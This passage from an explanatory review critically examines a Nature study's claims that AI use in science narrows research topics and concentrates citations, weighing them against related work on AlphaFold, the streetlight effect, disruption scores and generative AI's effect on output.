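The Gini coefficient for citations was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for non-AI papers. Its highest possible value approaches 1 as the number of papers grows. By a separate calculation, the citation counts of two random AI papers differ on average by about 1.51 times the mean for AI papers, while those of two random non-AI papers differ by about 1.38 times the mean for non-AI papers. Citations are more concentrated among AI papers, but they are also very unequal in the rest of science.

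The age of the papers may explain some of the difference in citation concentration, as it may for knowledge extent. A sample of AI papers may mix many new papers with a few older ones that have had years to accumulate citations. Age can't easily explain the whole difference, because citations to AI papers were also more concentrated when both groups included only papers from 2023 onwards.

The authors call the pattern a Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the way recognition goes to those who already have it. Unequal citations are consistent with such an effect, but they could also arise because a few papers are far more useful than the rest.

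Hao and colleagues go further and suggest that concentrated attention leads authors to "converge on the same solutions to known problems". In the accepted manuscript, they compared these authors to climbers who all take the same route up a popular mountain and never look for a higher one. Citation counts can't show whether this convergence is happening. The Gini coefficient would be the same whether thousands of papers cited one tool because they were all trying to improve it or because each applied it to a different problem.

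### "Lonely crowds"

The claim about duplicated work comes from an analysis of 590,325,130 pairs of papers in which both papers cite the same original. In 51,723,984 pairs, or 8.8%, one paper also cites the other. Hao and colleagues measured how far apart the papers in each pair lie in the embedding space.

The median distance was 18.11% larger for pairs of papers that do not cite each other than for pairs that do. But the closest pairs that do not cite each other were 76.51% closer together than the closest pairs that do. The authors infer that papers are sometimes very close together because the researchers were unaware of each other's work, which "indicates more overlapping research". They call the popular topics of AI research "lonely crowds", where many scientists work on similar things with little interaction.

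This analysis compares pairs of papers that cite each other with pairs that don't. It does not compare AI with non-AI research. Since AI papers are only 0.75% of the total, most of the pairs probably share a non-AI original, and the pattern may well hold for science in general. The researchers got consistent results when they repeated the analysis with Web of Science papers, with papers from 2023 onwards and with other ways of measuring distance, but none of these checks separates AI from non-AI originals.

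The only connection to AI is the 22% gap in engagement, which adds few non-citing pairs. If 8.8% of pairs around non-AI papers cite each other, 22% lower engagement would reduce the figure to about 6.8% for AI papers. The share of pairs that do not cite each other would then rise from 91.2% to 93.2%. This separate calculation uses the share for all sampled pairs as a stand-in for non-AI papers. Even if some non-citing pairs are duplicated work, lower engagement alone would produce only slightly more of them.

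The median result is evidence against duplication. Most papers that don't cite each other are on less similar subjects, which is a good reason for the lack of citations. Some of the 18.11% probably comes from SPECTER 2.0's training, which moved papers closer to the ones they cite.

The result for the closest pairs has a different problem, because the two groups differ in size. There are about 10.4 times as many pairs that do not cite each other as pairs that do, and a larger group has more chances to contain a very close pair. The closest non-citing pair would therefore tend to be closer even if both groups had the same spread of distances.

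How much closer depends on how rare very short distances are. The table shows the approximate difference that group size alone would produce under three assumptions, again from a separate calculation.

| Share of pairs within a short distance *d* grows in proportion to | Closest pair in the larger group |
|---|---|
| *d* | 90% closer |
| *d*² | 69% closer |
| *d*¹⁰ | 21% closer |

The reported 76.51% falls between the first two rows. Short distances are probably rare enough in an embedding space with many dimensions to make the last row more realistic, so group size may explain only part of the result. A fairer comparison would use the distance within which the closest 1% of each group fall, since this doesn't systematically shrink as a group gets larger. Hao and colleagues plot that value but don't give a percentage for it.

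Some of the closest pairs may be two versions of the same research. Scientists often present work at a conference and later publish a fuller version in a journal. The two abstracts can be nearly identical, both versions cite the same earlier papers, and the second doesn't always cite the first. One such pair among more than 500 million would be enough to set the minimum.

Two papers on almost the same subject may also be useful replication, as when each tests the same drug in a different group of patients. A missing citation doesn't show that two teams were unaware of each other, because teams that submit similar papers in the same month may have had no chance to cite each other's work.

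## Why does AI research gather on certain topics?

Scientists use AI far more on some topics than on others, and Hao and colleagues tested four possible reasons. AI use might be higher on topics that were already influential, topics where funders support it, topics that are naturally suited to it, or topics with plenty of data. Only the amount of data was clearly related to AI use.

For three of the tests, the researchers sorted the papers into 1,883 topics and calculated the share of AI papers in each. They then measured how closely that share (*x*) followed another property of the topic (*y*), using Pearson's correlation:

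r = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

An r of 1 or −1 means the topics fall exactly on a straight line, and an r of 0 means no sloped line fits them better than a flat one. The square of r is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Possible reason | What the researchers measured in each topic | r |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Average citations and disruption scores of non-AI papers | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
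| Funding | How far the chance that an AI paper had funding differed from the average | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Data | How often words such as "data" and "dataset" appear in titles and abstracts | 0.24, 0.36 and 0.43 in the three eras |

### Impact, funding and subject matter

The impact test addresses the possibility that topics where AI is little used were fading anyway. The correlation between a topic's impact and its AI use is below 0.1, so impact accounts for less than 1% of the variation in AI use. This is decent evidence that AI use doesn't simply follow the most cited topics, but the correlation would miss a curved relationship, such as AI being most common in topics of middling impact.

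The funding test draws on 31.1 million funding acknowledgements from 32,437 agencies. It records whether a paper had funding but not how much, so a small travel grant counts the same as a five-year programme. The measure is also noisy. A separate calculation gives an average of only about 165 AI papers per topic over 45 years, if each belongs to one topic. In a topic with five AI papers, the funded share rises by 20 percentage points if one more of them is funded. Random noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so the test could have missed a modest link.

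The test of whether some topics are naturally suited to AI is the weakest of the four. Non-AI papers cite AI papers more often than other AI papers do. Hao and colleagues conclude from this that AI research is not an isolated cluster and that there is "no obvious difference in topic selection" between AI and non-AI research. But a paper can cite work on a different topic, so citation patterns don't establish whether AI and non-AI papers study the same topics.

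Non-AI papers are also so numerous that they could easily supply most of the citations even if AI papers strongly preferred one another. Suppose AI papers made 20% of all citations to AI research. Non-AI papers would still make four times as many, but the average AI paper would cite AI research about 33 times as often as the average non-AI paper. (This separate calculation uses the overall AI share of 0.75%.)

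Some topics suit AI better than others. Medical scans are already digital images, and neural networks are good at tasks such as deciding whether a scan contains a tumour. Hao and colleagues list radiology and imaging among the most prominent subjects of AI papers in medicine.

### Counting the word "data"

Of the factors tested, only the abundance of data correlated clearly with AI use, and the correlation grew stronger with each era. By a separate calculation, the share of variation it accounted for rose from about 6% to 18%. The University of Chicago presents this as AI use shifting towards abundant data "at an accelerating pace as models have grown larger".

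However, the researchers estimated how much data each topic has by counting how often its papers mention data, which is a rough measure. Biologists have deposited more than 200,000 protein structures in a public archive, but an abstract that reports a new structure may never use the word "dataset". A small clinical study, by contrast, may mention its data several times.

AI papers may also raise the count of data words themselves, because their abstracts often identify the datasets used to train and test a model. Hao and colleagues measured a topic's impact using only non-AI papers, but they describe no such restriction for the data words. If they counted those words in all papers, a topic would look richer in data just because it had more AI papers.

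An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI papers contain on average 1.6 more data words per abstract than other papers on the same topic. Among the other papers, the average number of data words per abstract varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.2, and this variation is unrelated to AI. If the share of AI papers varies between topics with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the correlation between a topic's share of AI papers and its average use of data words would be 0.16. If AI then spreads unevenly and that standard deviation rises to 5 points, the correlation would be 0.37.

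So the correlation could rise from era to era because AI papers became more common, even if data attract AI no more strongly than before. The real effect may be much smaller than in the example. The researchers could settle this by counting data words only in non-AI papers, and they already have what they need to do it.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Abundant data can lead scientists to use AI, but scientists who want to use AI sometimes build datasets for that purpose.

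Differences in data between topics also can't explain all of the narrowing, because AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers even among topics whose papers mention data about equally often. Data could still contribute to narrowing within a topic. For example, if one large public archive covers a single disease, AI papers on the wider topic may concentrate on that disease.

### From plentiful data to neglected questions

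Hao and colleagues propose that AI research gathers on topics with plenty of data because AI models learn from examples and work best on questions that have many of them. In their account, scientists who choose those questions get results quickly, which leads to papers, citations and promotions. Other scientists notice and make the same choice, leaving fewer people to work on questions with little data, even if everyone agrees that those questions are important.

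The authors expect questions about how natural phenomena began to be among the topics that get less attention. The origin of life, for example, happened billions of years ago and left almost no direct evidence on which to train a model.

Their image of climbers crowding onto one mountain resembles hill-climbing, a search method in computing that always steps upwards and stops when every step leads down. Suppose height stands for how well science can explain or predict something, and the heights along a path are 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 6 and 9. A climber who starts at the left will stop at 5, because reaching 9 means going down to 2 first. A hundred climbers who start there will also stop at 5. AI might help them all reach 5 sooner, but somebody has to start elsewhere to find the 9.

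The climbing comparison assumes that a higher peak exists and that some climbers would have looked for it without AI. The study has no direct evidence for either assumption. It also doesn't follow scientists as they change topics, or test whether topics with little data lost researchers as AI spread. The correlation with data-related words gives some support to the first part of the explanation. The career results are consistent with the idea that rewards play a part, although much of the career gap probably comes from who takes up AI. Evidence that scientists follow one another and leave other questions behind has to come from other research.

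### The streetlight effect

Economists call the tendency to search where information already exists the "streetlight effect", after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues showed that accurate information can leave a group of rational people worse off.

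In the model, each person chooses one project in each of two rounds. A project's payoff can be low, medium or high, and after the first round everyone learns the payoffs of the projects somebody tried. People who choose the same project all receive its full payoff, much as many scientists can build on the same discovery.

In an example with invented payoffs, at least five people choose among five projects over two rounds. Each project has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. If nobody knows anything in advance, people spread out over all five projects in the first round and get 3 each on average. In the second round, they all move to the best project they found, which has a 67% chance of being worth 10. Each person can expect about 11 in total over the two rounds.

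Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 5. Trying an unknown project instead yields 3 on average, a loss of 2 in the first round. It also gives a 20% chance of finding a project worth 10, which would add 5 in the second round, but that chance is worth only 1 on average. So everyone chooses the known project twice and gets 10. Each person's choice is sensible, but they all end up with less than they would have had without the information, and nobody finds a project worth 10.

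Hoelzemann and colleagues tested a game like this online in December 2024. Groups told about a medium option earned 5% less and were 56% less likely to find the best option than groups given no information. Telling players about a poor option had no significant effect, and telling them about a very good one improved the results.

They then looked for the same pattern in research on the genes behind 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, a major breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely to follow than if early work had found only unpromising genes. Finding a moderately promising gene delayed a breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years.

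Diseases with a promising early gene could differ in other ways from diseases without one. The researchers therefore also ran an analysis based on genes that humans share with mice. Scientists tend to study these genes first because they are cheaper to study, and whether they turn out to be promising for a particular disease is closer to chance. This analysis confirmed the main result.

This is good evidence that scientists can crowd around what they already know and miss something better. But it doesn't involve AI, and the harm came from what the early data showed rather than from how much data there was. Counting data words can't separate topics with an excellent lead from those with a tempting but mediocre one. The effect was also weaker where researchers competed more strongly, and scientists often race to be first with a result.

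More data can also broaden research. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied what happened when images from NASA's Landsat satellites became cheaper and easier to share. They matched about 24,000 publications to almost 3,000 places and found that better access led to more, better and more varied research. It especially helped scientists with fewer resources. One likely reason for the difference is that satellites photograph neglected regions as well as popular ones, whereas early results on a disease draw attention to a few genes.

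### Two tools for studying proteins

Protein research allows a closer test of the study's explanation because biologists have a list of known proteins and can see which ones they have neglected. The field also has two tools that seem to have pushed scientists in opposite directions.

The older tool is Phaser, a program from 2003. Scientists often work out a protein's structure by firing X-rays at a crystal of it and reconstructing the shape from the pattern the rays make. Phaser speeds this up by starting from the known structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement, so it helps only when such a structure is available.

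Kim (2023), in *Shortcuts to Innovation*, compared groups of proteins that had at least one known structure with groups that had none, before and after Phaser's release. After the release, scientists solved relatively more structures in the groups with a known structure, where the program worked. These new structures were more carefully done but less important. They revealed less about what the proteins do, and fewer papers and patents built on them.

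This resembles what Hao and colleagues describe, because a tool that relied on existing data increased output and drew scientists to topics that others had already studied. But Kim compared the two groups with each other, so the unexplored proteins may have lost attention or may just have gained less than the others.

AlphaFold, the newer tool, seems to have had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein found that basic research shifted towards proteins without an earlier structure. They explain that a predicted structure can serve as the starting point for molecular replacement, so scientists no longer need to have solved a similar protein first. Before AlphaFold's predictions came out, just under half of the X-ray structures of proteins with no known relative had relied on molecular replacement. Afterwards, the share rose by 21 percentage points.

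Before AlphaFold, proteins with a known structure had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as proteins without one. The upper end of Hill and Stein's main estimate is a 40% relative increase in papers on proteins without a known structure. By a separate calculation, proteins with a known structure would still have about 6 to 13 times as many papers each after an increase of that size.

In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) studied 245,396 protein structures determined by experiment. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one for a closely similar protein more than a year earlier. The novel share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend.

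A falling share has to level off eventually, so the timing alone doesn't prove much. More convincing evidence is that the change appeared mainly among proteins for which AlphaFold's predictions were reliable. Sun and colleagues also found the change among papers that cite AlphaFold and no clear change among papers that don't. This is weaker evidence, because scientists who study an unfamiliar protein have more reason to use a prediction. The authors acknowledge that laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic and that other AI tools for proteins appeared around the same time.

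The shift also reached biologists who use structures but do not determine them. Sun and colleagues compared biomedical papers that use structural knowledge with papers that mention genes but do not use structures. By 2025, the share of papers on genes without an experimental structure was 5.22 percentage points higher among the papers using structural knowledge than expected from the earlier trends.

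Sun and colleagues explain the difference between the two tools by comparing a project's chance of success with and without each tool. Suppose a tool raises the chance from 80% to 88% for a familiar protein and from 10% to 30% for an unfamiliar one. The familiar protein is still the safer choice, but its chance of success has risen by a factor of only 1.1, while the unfamiliar protein's has tripled. More scientists will now find the unfamiliar protein worth trying. If a tool helps most with familiar proteins, as Phaser did, scientists have more reason to choose those instead.

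This is a better explanation than data abundance alone, since both tools depend on the same archive of known structures. But the authors developed it when they already knew the results for AlphaFold. A stronger test would be to predict which way a new tool will shift scientists' research before they start using it.

The findings on AlphaFold are compatible with the *Nature* study's finding that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. AlphaFold's makers built it where data were plentiful because they needed the structures that biologists had spent five decades collecting. Biologists have since used it in areas with little data. A biologist who looks up a predicted structure may not mention this in the abstract, and only about 2% of protein papers cited AlphaFold's main publications by 2024. The classifier probably counts many papers that used AlphaFold as non-AI, in which case some of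 the broadening that AI made possible appears in the comparison group.

### One method for every question

A field can also narrow in its methods while still studying many subjects. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of "monocultures of knowing", in which one way of asking and answering questions pushes out the others. They expect AI to favour questions that scientists can answer with numbers and predictions.

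Suppose doctors want to know why patients stop taking a medicine. A model trained on medical records might accurately predict who will stop, but interviews might be the only way to learn that the tablets are hard to swallow. If prediction becomes the standard for good research, fewer people will do those interviews.

Messeri and Crockett add that scientists may not notice the loss. They describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but are considering only those that AI tools can test. If Messeri and Crockett are right, scientists can't be counted on to correct the narrowing on their own. But their article is an argument about risks and doesn't measure how common such illusions are.

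Part of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found could be a monoculture of this kind, because their measure reflects methods as well as subjects. Scarce data would not be the main cause of that part, and collecting more might make it worse by extending the same techniques to new subjects.

Evans made a similar argument about online journals in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, his 2008 article in *Science*. Using a database of 34 million articles, he found that as more journal issues came online, scientists cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer journals and articles. He suggested that people who leafed through printed volumes came across work they weren't looking for. Searching online is faster, but links lead readers to work that is already popular.

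Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault disputed this in 2009. They measured the spread of citations across more than a century of papers and found that it was widening.

Both findings could be right. Evans related citations to how much of the literature was online, while Larivière and his co-authors measured the overall trend. Online access could have concentrated citations while other changes, such as longer reference lists, had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Similarly, AI papers can cover less ground than other papers while science as a whole becomes broader.

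## Is science as a whole becoming narrower?

The 4.63% figure compares a sample of AI papers with an equally large sample of other papers, and the AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. It doesn't measure whether science covers less ground than it used to. Yet Hao and colleagues also describe a trend. They write in the abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, and in the results that "the knowledge extent of entire scientific fields tends to shrink". Other researchers have repeated this stronger claim. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, cites the study as showing that "the volume of studied topics has narrowed by 4.63%".

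AI papers can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers without science as a whole becoming narrower. If a field has 10,000 papers on 100 topics and gains 75 AI papers that are all on one of them, the other 99 topics still have as many papers as before. Those topics lose research only if the AI papers displace work that scientists would otherwise have done on them, and the study doesn't measure this displacement.

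### What displacement would look like

At the study's overall share of AI papers, 0.75%, even complete displacement would hardly be noticeable. Suppose, in a separate calculation, that a science has 100 topics of equal size and that 99 of them each lose 0.75% of their papers to the remaining one. Entropy falls from 6.644 bits to 6.641, or by 0.05%.

But 0.75% is an average over 45 years, and AI is now much more common. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, looked at works whose abstracts report a research method. They estimated that 3.8% of these works in the health sciences reported an AI method in 2024, compared with 4.4% in the life sciences and 10.7% in the physical sciences and engineering, a group that includes computer science. If 10% of papers moved to one topic in the example above, the other topics would each lose a tenth of their papers and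 entropy would fall by 3.6%. So AI papers can't have displaced much of science over the whole period, but they could be starting to. This calculation also leaves out scientists who don't use AI but might move to topics that AI has made popular.

One way to look for displacement is to follow the same scientists before and after their first AI paper, and check whether they leave topics with little data and whether anyone takes their place. Another is to measure all papers in a subfield together, whether or not they use AI. If AI narrows science, the spread of these papers should fall fastest in the subfields where AI use has grown most. Hao and colleagues already have the embeddings to test this. They could sample 1,000 papers from each subfield in each year and plot their extent over time, but their article includes no such series.

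*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) comes closer to this test. After 2022, the topic breadth of papers changed no differently in subfields that had used more AI beforehand than in others, and papers were already becoming more focused before generative AI was widely available. This is some evidence against rapid displacement. However, if specialists divide a subject into smaller pieces, the field as a whole may cover more even though each paper covers less.

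The best evidence that AI moves scientists between topics is still the research on AlphaFold, and there they moved towards neglected proteins.

### Do AI papers differ in subject or only in method?

Shared method words, publication dates or a few odd records could also produce a gap between AI papers and other papers, even if AI papers didn't cover a narrower range of subjects. The entropy result mostly rules out the odd records. The results from 2023 onwards show that dates can't explain the whole gap, but Hao and colleagues give no percentage for that period and warn that the results for it "may appear less significant" than the general ones. Dates could therefore still account for a good part of the 4.63%. Comparing papers within tiers of similar topics doesn't rule out shared words, because AI papers use the same method vocabulary in every tier.

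Castro-Torres and his co-authors came closest to testing this independently. They used 227 million works from OpenAlex, the database the Nature study used, but covered every field and identified AI differently. A language model extracted the sentences about methods from each abstract, then listed the methods and classified each as AI or not. The researchers sorted the works into those with AI methods, other methods and no reported method. For each group, they calculated the share of a field's works in the five most common topics.

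In most fields, this share was about 20 percentage points higher for AI works than for the rest. Works with other methods or no method showed no apparent difference. Entropy was also lower for AI works. These results don't depend on distances between embeddings or on the farthest paper, so the gap is much less likely to be a quirk of how the *Nature* study measured breadth.

The topic shares don't settle whether the gap reflects a difference in subjects. Castro-Torres and colleagues adjusted most of their other results for the year of publication, but the topic shares are raw percentages. The topic labels may also reflect methods. According to the supplement by Hao and colleagues, "Artificial Intelligence" and "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" are among the prominent OpenAlex labels on AI papers, so a paper on kidney scans and a paper on lung scans could both be labelled as computer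 vision.

A separate calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose five equally common topics hold 30% of a field's non-AI works. If a third of the AI works fell under computer vision and the rest were distributed like the non-AI works, the top five AI topics would hold about 49%. That 19-point difference is nearly the whole 20-point gap, and it would appear even if the AI works covered as many diseases as the non-AI works.

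The comparison with "other methods" is also less informative than it seems. That group contains everything from interviews to gene sequencing, so it would look broad even if each technique in it were confined to a few topics. A fair comparison would be with one other widespread technique, matched by year and number of papers. The *Nature* study lacks this comparison too. Castro-Torres and his co-authors already have the data for it, because they used a list of 153 terms to find works that report linear models, such as logistic regression. If those works cluster as much as AI works do, the clustering is not specific to AI.

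The two teams also interpret the gap differently. Hao and colleagues think AI is drawing scientists towards a few topics, while Castro-Torres and colleagues think AI has so far spread only to the topics where it fits, leaving opportunities elsewhere "largely untapped". If Castro-Torres and colleagues are right, no topic has lost anything, and the gap should close as AI spreads. Tracking the gap from year to year would help to decide between the two interpretations.

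### Topic diversity since 2015

A few researchers have measured the trend directly. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The physics, mathematics and computer science papers came from the preprint server arXiv, and the health and life sciences papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles.

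They represented each paper by the technical terms in it and the share of each term. If two papers have shares *P* and *Q*, and *M* is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon distance between them is

JS = √[½ Σ *P*ᵢ log₂(*P*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *Q*ᵢ log₂(*Q*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ)]

The distance is 0 for papers with identical shares and 1 for papers with no terms in common. If one paper uses only "enzyme" and "membrane" and another uses only "membrane" and "virus", with each paper using its two terms equally often, the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. A discipline's topic diversity in a given year is the average distance over 100,000 random pairs of papers.

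The table shows the total change over the decade. These totals are a separate calculation from the published yearly slopes.

| Discipline | Change in average distance, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|
| Computer science | −0.016 |
| Health sciences | −0.003 |
| Life sciences | −0.003 |
| Physics | −0.002 |
| Mathematics | Less than −0.001 |

Only computer science shows a clear fall in breadth. The health and life sciences seemed to show one too, but when the researchers checked which terms the papers shared, they found that much of the similarity came from standard text about licences, data and each author's role, which more and more journals require. Filtering out 105 such phrases removed most of the decline. In the same way, the abstracts of AI papers could easily be similar because of how scientists describe neural networks rather than what they study.

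Bekkerman and colleagues conclude that diversity in the other four disciplines is practically unchanged. This may be too confident, because two random papers have so few terms in common that the average distance between them is always close to 1 and can hardly change. Suppose that papers on different topics are at a distance of 1 and papers on the same topic are at 0.9. With *k* topics of equal size, two random papers share a topic with probability 1/*k*, so the average distance is 1 − 0.1/*k*. If a discipline went from 100 topics to 50, its average would fall from 0.999 to 0.998, a smaller change than the one observed in physics. That observed change could just as well come from shared formatting or vocabulary, so the near-flat lines are weak evidence either way.

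Diversity in computer science fell almost steadily from 2015, well before ChatGPT, which the researchers attribute to the field converging on deep learning and then generative AI. Computer science also had the largest share of AI work of any field, at 23.5% of works with a reported method in 2024, according to Castro-Torres and his co-authors. This is roughly the pattern displacement would produce, although AI in computer science is often the subject of the research rather than a tool for studying something else. Hao and colleagues left the field out for that reason.

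Bekkerman and his co-authors say they found little evidence of the "AI paradox" in science as a whole. They looked for changes after 2022 and did not compare AI papers with other papers, so their finding doesn't refute the *Nature* study's comparison.

### Crowded fields

Citations provide a longer record of where scientists direct their attention. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers in a year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already well known. Evans also co-wrote the *Nature* study.

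In electrical engineering, for example, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations when it published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The ranking of the most cited papers also changes less from year to year as a field grows. Across all fields, the correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in a field with 100,000. New papers also become less disruptive in larger fields, according to the estimates in the table.

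| Papers in the field that year | Share with a disruption score above 0 | Share in the top 5% for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. First, readers with too many papers to read rely on famous ones to understand new work, so authors relate their own papers to the famous ones. Second, new ideas compete with one another when many appear at once. They compare a field to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, one grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small slides interfere with one another and none gets far.

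They acknowledge they can't rule out other causes. The most obvious is time, since fields grow as they mature and may settle on a core of accepted work regardless of their size. The effect of size remained after they accounted for time, but it is still an association. The finding also concerns which papers scientists cite, and scientists in a field can cite the same fifty classics while studying more topics than ever.

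The article suggests another way AI could affect science, though it isn't about AI. If AI helps scientists publish more, fields will get larger, and attention could become more concentrated even if AI papers were as varied as other papers. The effect would probably be small at first. The study's matched comparison found a gain in output of roughly a tenth. If a field with 10,000 papers a year grew by that much, the share of papers with a positive disruption score would fall from 27% to about 26%, according to a separate calculation from the table.

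### The dispute over disruption

The best-known evidence that science is changing for the worse is a 2023 *Nature* article by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from six decades and found that both had become much less disruptive, as the University of Minnesota reported in *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*. Li said this kind of decline was part of the puzzle that led to the AI study.

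In a 2024 preprint, *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Vincent Holst and colleagues objected to the finding because the database lists no references for some papers. Such a paper gets a disruption score of 1, the highest possible, as soon as anyone cites it, because no later paper can be counted as citing its references. If these records are more common among older papers, the average score will fall over time even if science hasn't changed.

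Holst and his co-authors found that the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents once they accounted for these records. They also explained why a decline remains when researchers shuffle the citations at random. The shuffling keeps each paper's number of references, so papers with none still score 1.

*Nature* published a version of the critique on 12 August 2026, as The Economist reported in *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. In its new, milder title, dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied in the same journal. They reran the analysis with the critics' data, exclusions and statistical model, and still found a decline as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. They add that a fifth of the works in the critics' data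 are not research, and that many of these are editorials, obituaries or children's books, which by their nature have no references.

Both sides agree that works without references can distort the score, and they now disagree mostly about how much of the decline remains when those works are excluded. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 105 studies and report that the large majority found a decline, including some that used the text of patents or the sound of music instead of citations. But Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote this inventory, and it draws mainly on work that cites four articles behind the disruption measure, so it may miss sceptics who use other methods.

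Three studies on the list are exceptions. One found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, and another found the same after 2010 for economics papers related to machine learning. The third covered 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found no real trend after controls. Wu and colleagues respond that the steepest fall came between 1945 and 1990. If that is right, AI can't have been the main cause, because very few scientists used it then.

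Some researchers reject the measure itself. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larregue and Gingras (2026) object to a recent *Science* article that used the score to argue that older scientists do less disruptive work. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested several versions of the score. Their tests included whether each version could identify papers independently known to be highly disruptive, and whether it did so better than a citation count. They found substantial limitations in several widely studied versions.

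Even a perfect disruption score would not measure breadth, because a field could make small advances on many topics or repeatedly overturn its ideas about a single protein.

### Is a narrower science worse?

Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between a subfield's breadth and its citations or disruption score. At face value, this suggests that a modest narrowing would do little harm.

But the doubts about the disruption score apply to this result too, since a poor measure of innovation would correlate only weakly with anything. Subfield size could also hide a benefit of breadth. If large subfields tend to be broader, and crowding makes their papers less disruptive, the two effects could cancel out. Hao and colleagues describe no adjustment for subfield size.

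Diversity matters mainly because nobody knows in advance which line of research will succeed. Suppose ten teams can choose among ten lines, and each line independently has a 10% chance of leading to a major discovery, however many teams pursue it. If all ten teams choose the same line, the chance of a discovery is 10%. If each team chooses a different line, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Each team's own chance of success is 10% in both cases, so no team has a reason of its own to prefer the arrangement that is better for everyone.

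Such a benefit would hardly show up in the study's averages. In about a third of cases, the ten teams that spread out would still find nothing. When they succeeded, the discovery might be one paper among thousands, and scientists might not recognise its importance for decades. A neglected line of research is also hard to restart, because the people who knew the techniques have retired without training anyone.

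The example assumes that extra teams on the same line of research add nothing, which is often wrong. A vaccine may need ten teams working on the same virus. Chu and Evans's sandpile also gives a reason not to maximize the number of new ideas, since ideas that arrive too fast can keep one another from being properly considered. Chu and Evans want scientists to concentrate on promising new ideas instead of old ones, which is different from spreading out evenly.

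Economic models by Gans, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises, give another reason for caution. In these models, AI fills in the gaps between things scientists already know. An AI of limited or moderate power makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it. Only a sufficiently capable AI leads them to do more novel research. But this research spreads knowledge more thinly, which in the models can slow economic growth even though the AI makes scientists more productive.

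## Does generative AI have the same effects?

Most AI papers in the *Nature* study used AI to analyse data. Generative AI can also suggest questions, write code and draft papers, so it could affect scientists' choices in ways the older tools could not.

### Papers from 2023 onwards

Hao and colleagues repeated most of their analysis on the 4,797,614 papers that appeared from 2023 onwards. The results on citations, breadth and engagement all went in the same direction as in the main analysis. But they don't give percentages for this period, so it's impossible to tell whether any of the gaps has grown or shrunk since ChatGPT's release.

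The samples are also much smaller. The engagement result rests on 518,156 original papers, compared with 23.3 million for the whole period. These papers are at most 27 months old, and citations to AI papers rise faster than citations to other papers in the first years and fall faster after their peak. Comparing papers this young may therefore favor AI papers.

Hao and colleagues could not repeat the career analysis for generative AI, because it takes years of publications to see a junior scientist become a project leader. Their analysis also excluded everyone who published after 2022, so there would have been nobody to study.

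Even the results they did reproduce are only partly about generative AI. Convolutional neural networks were still the most common method in these AI papers, and scientists who used a chatbot without mentioning it in the abstract are in the comparison group. Papers published by March 2025 also usually report work from 2024 or earlier. Models that reason at length before answering were only just becoming available then, and few laboratories had agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves. Researchers studying generative AI have had to look for its traces more directly.

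### More manuscripts

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for those traces in 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They compared the words in pre-2023 abstracts with those in GPT-3.5 rewrites of the same abstracts, then flagged later abstracts that resembled the rewrites. They counted an author as an adopter from the first flagged abstract onwards. The table shows how much adopters' output rose relative to that of similar non-adopters.

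| Repository | Main subjects | Preprints | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 1.2 million | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 221,000 | 52.9% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 676,000 | 59.8% |

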